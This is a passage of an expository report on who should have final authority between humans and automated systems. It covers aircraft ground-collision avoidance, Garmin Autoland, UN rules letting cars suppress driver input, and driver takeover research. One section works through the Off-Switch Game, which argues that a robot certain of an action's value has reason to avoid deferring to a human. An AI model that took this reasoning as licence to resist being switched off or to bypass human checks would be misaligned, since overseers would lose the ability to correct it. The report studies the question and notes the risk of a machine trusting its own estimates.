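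Engineers had to test how much intervention to allow. An F-16 test programme for automatic ground collision avoidance at first let pilots override the system at any time, because they insisted on final authority. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on the programme, on the result. A wrong input lasting just 0.3 seconds could lose an aircraft hundreds of feet of height, which it does not have when pulling up at the last moment. The team therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during the manoeuvre. Pilots could still pull up harder, and they could cancel the manoeuvre with a paddle switch at the base of the stick or by pushing with 19 pounds of force.

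This arrangement stops a disoriented pilot from disrupting the recovery with a stray movement, while letting an alert pilot cancel it deliberately. It works only if the two kinds of input are easy to tell apart. A disoriented pilot convinced the aircraft is climbing might still press the paddle.

By the end of testing in 2010, the system had performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. If these had been independent trials, they would support a failure rate below about 0.18 per cent. But many took place on the same flight, so the uncertainty is larger.

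The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service in late 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives an undated count of 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, and each save depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is hard to dispute in some cases, such as those of two F-16 pilots who, Popular Science reported, passed out over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the software took over.

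Those two pilots could not disagree with the system. Their survival is good evidence for letting a machine act when the pilot cannot, but it is little evidence about who should prevail when a conscious pilot objects. The Air Force has continued to extend the system, and *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes upgrades under way in May.

### The crew that left Autoland on

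Both pilots were conscious during the first emergency use of Garmin Autoland. On 20 December 2025, they were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200 from Aspen, Colorado, without passengers, when the cabin lost pressure at about 23,000 feet. They put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft's emergency descent mode engaged automatically, and Autoland then selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, flew there, landed and stopped on the runway.

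The pilots could have taken over. The Civil Aviation Authority explains that pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke cancels Autoland at any time. In AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the chief executive of Buffalo River Aviation, the aircraft's operator, said the pilots left Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and the system was "binary (all-or-nothing)". They monitored it and stood ready to fly by hand if it malfunctioned.

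If that account is right, the pilots had the last word and chose to let the machine continue. That is consistent with IFALPA's position, which is about the crew's right to choose and doesn't require them to fly by hand. But the account comes from the company responsible for the flight, and we can't know from a safe landing whether the pilots would have done worse by hand.

Autoland's all-or-nothing design also limited the crew's choices. They could not, for example, let it fly the plane while they corrected its repeated, false broadcasts of "pilot incapacitation". Another pilot heard one of the crew on the emergency frequency reporting the loss of pressure, but the tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic.

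Leaving Autoland on also had risks. It does not detect other aircraft or respond to TCAS orders, so it could break the coordination between aircraft that TCAS depends on. It also will not abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway. These gaps are acceptable for passengers whose pilot is unconscious, because the alternative is probably a crash, but a conscious crew has to weigh them against the risk of flying by hand.

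Garmin's Autoland is spreading quickly, but one landing in a real emergency is very little experience. Garmin had fitted the system to more than 800 new aircraft by the middle of 2024. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026). Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

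Garmin also makes a system that moves from one arrangement to another as the pilot's behaviour changes. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, described it in 2020. If the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly, the system gently nudges the controls, which is a soft limit. If the pilot keeps fighting the nudges, as a disoriented one might, a second mode levels the aircraft. If the pilot doesn't turn that mode off, Autoland begins. The design assumes that a pilot who keeps resisting and then does nothing is in trouble, but the pilot can still cancel at every stage.

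### When a car may ignore its driver

Some automated cars are allowed to overrule their drivers. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour. Its introduction states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but paragraph 6.3.6 allows the car to reduce or suppress the driver's input on any control if it "has detected an imminent collision risk due to this driver input".

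The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car braking at that rate needs about 111 metres to stop. If a driver looks up, panics and steers towards a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead in the next lane, the car may therefore ignore the steering input. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed.

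In ordinary circumstances, the driver can override the same car more easily. Braking harder than the system does will override it. So will steering with enough force for long enough, and the threshold depends partly on whether the driver is attentive. When a collision is imminent, however, steering may no longer override the system. Pressing the accelerator may override the speed set by the system, but not in a way that makes the system break the regulation's other requirements.

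Whether this power makes driving safer depends on how well the car recognises a collision that the driver would cause. The driver may be swerving towards the lorry to avoid something the sensors missed, such as a person on the road. The regulation permits suppression but does not require it, so manufacturers can decide how often to take that risk. The car must record when it reduces or suppresses an input, so investigators can at least check afterwards whether the car was right to intervene.

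### The off-switch game

Whether a machine should defer to a person depends on how often each of them is wrong and how serious their mistakes are. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model of this problem to work out when an AI system would have a reason to let people switch it off. The same calculation applies when a designer decides who should have the last word.

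In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The robot doesn't know *U* exactly. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. If Δ is positive, the robot does better by deferring.

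Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting without deferring to a person is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A person who never errs would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to that person is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The robot should defer even though it is 90 per cent sure that its action is good, because the person will stop the action if it is bad.

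Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e* in either case. Wrongly stopping good actions costs 9*e* on average and wrongly allowing bad ones costs 5*e*, so deferring is worth 9 − 14*e*. That is better than acting alone only if

9 − 14e > 4, which gives e < 5/14 ≈ 36%

In this example even a rather unreliable person is worth consulting. But if the robot is certain of the action's value, it has a reason to avoid deferring unless the person makes perfect decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

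### Problems with applying the model

Designers need to know the operator's error rate to use the 36 per cent threshold, and they usually don't. The rate may also differ between good and bad actions. If an operator wrongly stops good actions at rate *f* and wrongly allows bad ones at rate *m*, deferring to them is better only when 9*f* + 5*m* is below 5. An operator who catches every bad action but stops 60 per cent of the good ones does worse than no supervisor, because the lost benefits outweigh the harm prevented.

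Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, a person who wrongly stops the +10 action 27 per cent of the time would allow the −50 action less than 1 per cent of the time, which makes deferring worth about 6.5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the mathematics to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, on the grounds that the original assumptions are typically unrealistic. Operators of physical machines may instead make more mistakes when more is at stake, because the most dangerous emergencies are often also the most confusing, as they were for the 737 MAX crews.

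The basic game also has no penalty for waiting. If the penalty is 2, perhaps because the car gets closer to the obstacle, the break-even error rate falls from 36 to 21 per cent. If it is more than 5, even a perfect supervisor isn't worth waiting for. Auto-GCAS is an extreme case because it acts so late that pausing to ask the pilot would mean hitting the ground.

A more serious difficulty is that the robot relies on its own estimates. Suppose it thinks the action is bad 10 per cent of the time when the true figure is 30 per cent, and the person errs 40 per cent of the time. By the robot's estimates, acting alone is worth 4 and deferring only 3.4, so it acts. The true values are −8 for acting alone and −1.8 for deferring. Doing nothing, at 0, would have been best, but deferring even to this person would have prevented most of the loss. Because a machine that misjudges the danger will also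 misjudge when to defer, designers shouldn't let its confidence determine how much authority people have.

A software error can also spread through an entire fleet in a faulty update, while one pilot's bad decision usually affects only one flight. Two designs with the same average error rate may therefore carry different risks of disaster, and the average value in the off-switch game doesn't reflect this difference.

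People may want a human to have the last word even if the results are somewhat worse. Passengers might accept the risk of a pilot's mistake more readily than the risk of a mistake by a program nobody can question, and a person can explain the decision and answer for it. Others would say that the people who die because of a worse decision gain nothing from knowing who made it. Inagaki and Sheridan's view that final authority should depend on the context allows for both concerns. The model can include the value of human authority as a bonus for deferring. A bonus of 2 would raise the break-even error rate to 50 per cent, but someone still has to decide how much extra harm to accept in exchange for human authority.

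## How quickly and how well do people take over when the machine asks?

A Level 3 car drives itself until it reaches a limit, such as the end of the motorway, and then asks the driver to take over. Researchers have studied these takeovers in well over a hundred experiments. Most measured takeover time, the seconds from the request to the driver's first control action. Takeover time is easy to record, but it doesn't measure how well the driver takes over, since a driver can start steering quickly and still hit another car.

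### From the chime to steady driving

A driver who is watching a film on a tablet when the takeover chime sounds has to notice it, look up, put the tablet down, and get her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. She also has to work out what is ahead and beside her, and decide whether to brake, change lanes or keep going. After she acts, she corrects her speed and position for some seconds until the car is steady. These steps overlap, so her hands may reach the wheel well before she knows what is around her.

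Experimenters disagree about when to stop timing a takeover. Some stop when the driver presses a button or touches the wheel. Others wait for a deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer the second definition. They cite evidence that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet in place hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A hand on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver understands what is happening.

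A 2-degree turn of the steering wheel shows that the driver has begun to take over, but not how well, since a panicked swerve passes that threshold as easily as a careful lane change. Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by what follows, such as how hard the driver brakes and how close the car comes to hitting something. Liang and colleagues counted 38 such indicators and found no accepted standard among them. Some of the indicators conflict. One research team treated a wide margin before a possible collision as a sign of a good takeover, while another objected that drivers often get that margin by braking abruptly.

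### What 129 studies found

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Much of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one of the fastest experiments, people took 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. In the slowest, the car counted down from 60 seconds and drivers took over after about 20 seconds.

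To find out what makes drivers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
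| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

Watching a film on a fixed screen delays a driver's takeover much less than holding a tablet does. Moving the arms from a device to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request, so Zhang and colleagues recommend against using handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

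Age had no consistent effect, although older people generally react more slowly in simple tests and the comparisons covered wide age gaps, such as groups with average ages of 20 and 70. Older drivers may compensate by paying less attention to other tasks and taking over promptly even when they could wait. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young and old drivers both took about 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. In another, older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds and younger ones 3.6.

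A carmaker could not safely use these averages to decide how long drivers should get to take over, and Zhang and colleagues warn against doing so. The averages leave out people who never responded, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition, which gave many of them practice. A driver who gets their first takeover request months after buying the car will probably be slower than the average participant.

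### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Drivers who have time to spare don't respond as fast as they can. They check the mirrors, adjust their posture and look at the traffic before they take over. In the studies Zhang and colleagues collected, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones.

In a 2024 experiment included in Liang and colleagues' review, Wu and colleagues tested four time budgets at 60 km/h. Subtracting the average takeover time from each budget gives the time a typical driver had left.

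| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers who had more time took over at most 1.4 seconds later, so most of the extra time was left for the manoeuvre. With the 3-second budget, they had less than a second left to avoid the hazard. A very short takeover time can therefore indicate danger, because drivers under pressure tend to brake or steer too hard.

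Experimenters recommend giving drivers anywhere from about 5 to 15 seconds to take over. Many experiments use 7 seconds, but the 2013 study that popularized this figure also found that drivers given only 7 seconds had a poor grasp of the situation.

Liang and colleagues propose that takeovers improve as drivers get more warning, reach a peak and then get slightly worse. If the car asks for help long before any problem is visible, the driver may take the request for a false alarm and go back to watching a film. This curve is a hypothesis, and Liang and colleagues call for experiments to measure it. They expect safety to stay high beyond the peak, so much of the decline would be in comfort and efficiency. Not everyone would find a long wait uncomfortable, since older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15.

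### How many drivers would be too slow?

A car at 120 km/h covers 333 metres in 10 seconds. Suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5. This distribution is only an illustration, but its average of 2.8 seconds is close to the one Zhang and colleagues found. The share of drivers who take longer than 7 seconds is

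P(T > 7) = 1 − Φ(ln(7/2.5) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(2.06) ≈ 2%

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. About 0.3 per cent take longer than 10 seconds.

These shares are too optimistic if the time budget ends at a stationary lorry, because the driver also needs room to stop. Hard braking from 120 km/h takes roughly 80 metres, which the car would otherwise cover in 2.4 seconds. With a 7-second warning, the driver must therefore start braking within 4.6 seconds, and 11 per cent of drivers would be too late. With a 10-second warning, the deadline is 7.6 seconds, and 1.3 per cent would miss it. Some of these drivers might still steer around the lorry, or the car might brake by itself.

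The calculation also assumes that everyone responds eventually. If one driver in 100 is fast asleep, the share who miss the 7.6-second deadline rises from 1.3 to 2.3 per cent. Allowing more time would help the slow drivers, but at least 1 per cent would still miss the deadline unless the signal woke those who were asleep.

### A second meta-analysis

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis combined 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving and disagreed with earlier work on several points. Sekadakis's *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving* gives their equation for average takeover time. An alert shortens it by 4.1 seconds, and a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, shortens it by 0.9 seconds. Each step up in traffic volume shortens it by 0.7 seconds, and each extra second of time budget adds 0.1 seconds.

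Zhang and colleagues found that a takeover request made drivers only 0.58 seconds faster, and that traffic slowed them down. They also found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations, whereas the Athens equation adds 2.3 seconds for urgency. The equation also adds 0.034 seconds for each year of age, a difference of about 1.4 seconds between drivers aged 30 and 70.

The Athens equation compares experiments that differ in many ways, so a study with an alert may also have had an easier task or a better simulator. The 0.58-second figure comes from comparisons within the same experiment, so it is the better guide to what an alert would add to a particular car. Sekadakis also lists "driver alertness" among the influences where the equation has "Driver Alert", though a driver being alert differs from a car sounding an alarm. Both results on traffic could be right, since a busy road may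 keep drivers watchful and also give them more to check before they act.

Across the analyses, people took over more slowly when they had more time to do so. The Athens results also suggest that fast takeovers are often rough. NRSO, the road-safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, reports that shorter takeover times went with stronger forward and sideways acceleration and less steady lane-keeping.

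### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and drivers who know they are safe in a simulator may not hurry. Zhang and colleagues think effects are likely to go in the same direction on the road, even if the exact times differ. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) add that participants knew they were in an experiment and that few of the studies involved trucks.

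*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies. Takeover times were shorter and crashes fewer in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave the driver no other task, though only eight of the studies reported how many participants crashed. A carmaker that relied on such simple tests could easily underestimate how much time drivers need to take over.

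Test drivers on public roads appear to take over faster than people in simulators, but they are paid to watch the road and expect to have to take over. Their times are therefore a poor guide to how quickly an owner using a tablet would respond. A 2019 study of 1,143 takeovers during automated-vehicle tests in California found averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds from its data, less than half of Zhang and colleagues' figure.

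### Helping drivers take over

The simplest improvement is to make the takeover request something drivers can hear or feel, since someone who is reading can miss a dashboard light. Signals that also show where the hazard is did not make drivers faster in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, but they might help drivers choose the right action.

A better interface can make takeovers slower. In a simulator, Sekadakis compared an ordinary display with one that combined sights, sounds and vibrations and adapted to the driver. With the adaptive interface, drivers noticed the request sooner but took longer to complete the takeover. They were also less distracted and had fewer close encounters with other vehicles. Participants' opinions of the interface were more mixed than these measurements.

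When a takeover can be predicted well in advance, the car can issue the request in stages, first announcing the takeover and later commanding it. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested staged requests for scheduled takeovers. The benefits were largest for women and for people who did not respond until the command. The second result is encouraging because late responders have the least time left.

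#### Adaptive time budgets

Liang and colleagues want the car to predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car could base its prediction on the traffic, where the driver is looking, and whether the driver's hands are free. Liang and colleagues used the budgets recommended in earlier studies to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. In a separate experiment with buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the researchers' limit.

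A fixed time budget can also be unsuitable at some speeds. One study judged 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. An adaptive system could correct for that, but if it misclassifies a drowsy driver as alert, it will issue the takeover request too late, so the buffer has to cover such errors.

A car cannot adjust how much time it gives the driver to take over if it has only just detected the hazard. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, limits the method to takeovers that the car can foresee, such as those for roadworks or bad weather. When an obstacle suddenly enters the lane, the car has to respond by itself.

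Roadworks add another difficulty because every driver of an automated car may get a takeover request at about the same place. Sekadakis simulated traffic on a real 50-kilometre stretch of motorway and found that cars had smaller safety margins during takeovers, however much time drivers had to respond. The effect was concentrated around lane closures and the points where the automation had to stop driving.

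#### Gradual transfer of steering

In an ordinary takeover, the car gives up the steering all at once. It could instead hand it over gradually, over a few seconds. In a simple version, the steering angle is *w* times the driver's input plus (1 − *w*) times the automation's, and *w* rises from 0 to 1. When *w* is 0.5, if the automation is holding the wheels straight and the driver jerks the steering by 10 degrees, the car responds as if the driver had steered by 5 degrees.

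Sharing the steering between driver and car during a handover softens a panicked overcorrection, but it also halves a swerve that the driver needs to make. It therefore suits an unhurried handover on a straight road better than an emergency. Because neither the driver nor the car is fully in control during this period, the car has to show clearly how much each is steering.

#### Practice

Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gain from having a takeover request at all, and they suggest putting effort into preparing and training drivers instead of inventing new kinds of alert. But people in these experiments usually repeated the takeover in the same session or the next one, so the results don't show that an hour of training would still help a year later, especially in a car that rarely requests a takeover.

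### What the car must do if nobody responds

UN Regulation 157 sets a minimum time that a Level 3 car must normally wait for the driver to respond to a takeover request. If the car is going to reach a known limit, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the request early enough that it can stop before that point even if the driver never reacts. If something unexpected makes a takeover necessary, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving while it waits, and must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds.

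If the driver does not take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began, although it may start immediately after a severe fault. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

At 120 km/h, a car that keeps its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at that rate travels about 470 metres before it stops. It can plan that far ahead for a motorway exit on its map, but probably not for a load that has just fallen off a lorry. When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

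The 10 seconds are fairly generous compared with the experiments, and Liang reports that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers the same time on the road. The rule also allows for people who never respond, which matters more for safety than a few extra seconds would. But when nobody responds, the car may stop in a lane with moving traffic.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first general regulation on automated driving, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some smaller vehicles. The regulation, numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), was announced on 24 June (ERTICO, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor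 their vehicles after sale and fit them with data recorders. UN News expected the regulation to enter into force about a month after its adoption.

UN News describes duties for manufacturers but mentions none for the fallback user, the person who must be ready to take over in a vehicle that still needs one. The draft did include a clause about gaze directed at the area relevant to driving, which negotiators reworded in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

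### Level 3 cars on the market

Carmakers have been less enthusiastic than regulators about Level 3. Stellantis presented a Level 3 system in February 2025 but had not launched it by August, when the company cited limited demand. Mercedes-Benz, one of the first companies to sell such a system, left it out of the revised S-Class in early 2026, reportedly because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to develop. Level 3 is hard to make profitable because the manufacturer has to pay for a car that can drive without supervision, while the buyer still has to stay awake to take over.

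Others have moved towards Level 3. In December 2025 China approved its first two Level 3 models for use on designated roads, one at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h. These limits make crashes less severe and also make takeovers easier, because a car at 50 km/h covers only 139 metres in 10 seconds. General Motors has announced a system for 2028 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road.

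### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

Most automated cars on the road are still Level 2, where Regulation 157's 10-second wait does not apply. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was driving at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui, in eastern China, with its Level 2 system engaged. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the motorway and diverted traffic to the other side.

According to data that Xiaomi released after the crash, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, steering and braking. The car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, and three people died. The car's last recorded speed before the impact was about 97 km/h.

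By the usual measure this was an excellent takeover, much faster than the 2.72-second average in the experiments. But a car at 116 km/h needs about 75 metres to stop under hard braking and covers only 64 metres in two seconds, so a warning two seconds before the impact would have been too late even if the driver had reacted instantly. If the warning came four seconds before the impact, the driver had to be braking hard within about 1.7 seconds to stop in time. The recorded braking was only partial, perhaps because the driver was still working out what was ahead.

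Xiaomi's Level 2 system let people drive at 116 km/h at night but detected a closed carriageway only a few seconds away, so it depended on the driver to notice the danger first. Xiaomi could say that a driver using a Level 2 system should have been watching and could have slowed down before any warning. The data also show earlier alerts about inattention and hands off the wheel.

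## Do people step in when the machine fails without warning?

The Xiaomi driver got a warning, though it came late. A Level 2 system can also fail without any warning, because it cannot alert the driver to an obstacle it has not detected. Researchers call this a silent failure. The car keeps steering smoothly, perhaps towards a parked lorry, and the driver has to work out from the road alone that something is wrong.

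Drivers often step in without being asked. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems on ordinary roads. They excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, leaving 6,206 takeovers during lane keeping or car following. In 65.6 per cent of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged. That is partly because pressing the brake switches many of these systems off.

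The danger often kept growing for a moment after the driver took over. A standard measure of this danger is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres behind another and gaining 10 metres a second has three seconds left. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5 per cent of them, the shortest time to collision came in the five seconds after the system disengaged rather than the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

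Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, and used it to estimate how a person would have handled the approach. The more the car's closing speed exceeded the model's at the same distance, the more likely drivers were to take over. Drivers seem to notice when a car gets closer to the one ahead than they would have let it. But a failure at night or behind a bend may look like normal driving until the last second or two.

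A collection of takeovers can't show how often drivers fail to take over. Wang and Zhou recorded the takeovers in their collection with openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to their own cars, and openpilot was driving in about a third of the clips. In September 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

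### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Some drivers who fail to step in are looking straight at the danger. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In the main scenario, 76 people supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond.

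Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, crashed with their eyes on the object. They crashed even though the researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and had reminded some of them to watch the road or hold the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed did not understand that they needed to act. All of these drivers had high trust in the car, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

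With only 76 drivers, the true share could be between roughly 19 and 39 per cent. People on a test track, like those in a simulator, may feel too safe to hurry. On the other hand, these drivers had only half an hour to learn to trust the car, whereas an owner has months.

More recent experiments have made silent failures easier to study but less surprising to participants. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated car headed for a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions.

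### Why attention fades

People are bad at watching reliable machines, for reasons that have little to do with character. Drivers may not manage even the half-hour that Bainbridge cited as the limit on effective watching. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* cites evidence that people supervising automation struggle to stay vigilant even for short periods, and that their minds wander when the task is monotonous. They may still be looking at the road when this happens.

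Trust also grows with every uneventful trip. Suppose a driver has made 5,000 trips with the system on, about ten years of commuting, and it has never failed. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance that it will fail on the next one. If someone starts out treating every possible failure rate as equally likely and then sees *k* failures in *n* trips, the estimate is

(k + 1) / (n + 2) = (0 + 1) / (5,000 + 2) = 1 in 5,002

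On the next trip, then, careful watching has a 1 in 5,002 chance of making a difference, while a message on the phone is interesting now. Even a driver who knows that one failure could kill may struggle to keep watching at those odds, especially after paying attention 5,000 times with no visible benefit.

By the same rule, the chance of getting through another 5,000 trips without a failure is only 5,001/10,001, or about 50 per cent. If a million drivers had the same record, about 200 of them would have a failure on their next trip. A risk that one person can hardly notice can therefore be far too high for a manufacturer or regulator to accept.

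Laplace's rule also assumes that the next trip resembles the earlier ones. A software update, or the first drive through roadworks at night, makes the old record less relevant, but the driver's trust doesn't reset when conditions change. There is some evidence that people adjust to risks they can see, but silent failures are hardest to catch when the road looks safe. In *How Can I Trust You?*, 40 participants rated their trust in driving automation at an average of 3.77 in a high-risk drive and 5.72 in a low-risk one.

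Warnings can add to the problem. If a car warns its driver before 19 out of 20 failures, a trip without a warning has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a failure, so the driver is right to feel reassured. But that reassurance can leave the driver unprepared for the one failure in 20 that comes without a warning.

Drivers who have learned to trust the machine have drawn a reasonable conclusion from experience, but they are applying it where it no longer holds. This differs from carelessness in the usual sense, which means knowing about a danger and ignoring it. Fines and stern instructions may discourage people who knowingly take a risk, but they do little for people who don't believe there is one, as the drivers on the test track showed.

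### Following a robot that has already failed

People may keep trusting a machine after they have seen it make a mistake. The classic evidence is an experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues published in 2016, in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it went the wrong way. Smoke then filled the hallway and an alarm went off. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, and all 26 participants followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in.

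Only 13 of those people had seen the robot fail. If all 13 followed it, as many as 21 per cent of the wider population could still refuse to. Robinette's team also tested more obvious errors on even smaller groups. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still didn't leave by the door they had come in through.

The result may not hold everywhere, because in the team's earlier computer simulations people became less willing to follow a robot after it made a mistake. Real smoke and a real alarm may leave people less time to reconsider, or participants may have guessed that a university would not put them in danger. The experiment is better evidence that people can follow a faulty robot under pressure than it is of how many people would.

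### Can a display reveal what the car has missed?

A car can't warn about something it hasn't detected, but it can show what it has detected so that the driver can notice what is missing. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this idea with 48 drivers in a simulator. One display drew coloured boxes around the people and vehicles the car had recognised, another drew a green line along its planned path, and a third did both. In a silent failure, a pedestrian might have no box, or the green line might run straight through them.

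Each driver met six silent failures. Drivers rated their own awareness of the situation higher with the boxes than with no display. They rated it lower with the boxes and path combined than with the boxes alone, perhaps because there was too much to look at. Drivers who were more aware were more likely to take over successfully, but the type of display had no significant direct effect on success. The study could easily have missed such an effect, because its four display conditions were split between day and night and only six people saw each combination.

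Showing the planned path as a green line raised trust, even though the car failed in all six events. The boxes did more to help drivers notice mistakes, but a carmaker that judged displays by how much customers trusted them would choose the green line.

Darkness and hidden hazards had much clearer effects. Drivers succeeded less often at night and had about 0.6 seconds less to spare when they did take over. They had about 1.1 seconds more to spare when the hazard was in plain view than when it emerged from behind something. Wang and colleagues suggest in their discussion that drivers were more aware at night, but the awareness ratings in their results were lower at night than during the day.

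### A month with Autopilot

The best evidence on how drivers change with experience comes from studies in which researchers lend cars to volunteers. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None of them had used partial automation before. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collaborated on the study with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

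At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it flashed a light and displayed a written reminder for up to about 15 seconds. It then added a tone, and later a continuous alarm. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 reminders, and 98 per cent of these ended before the first tone.

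| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
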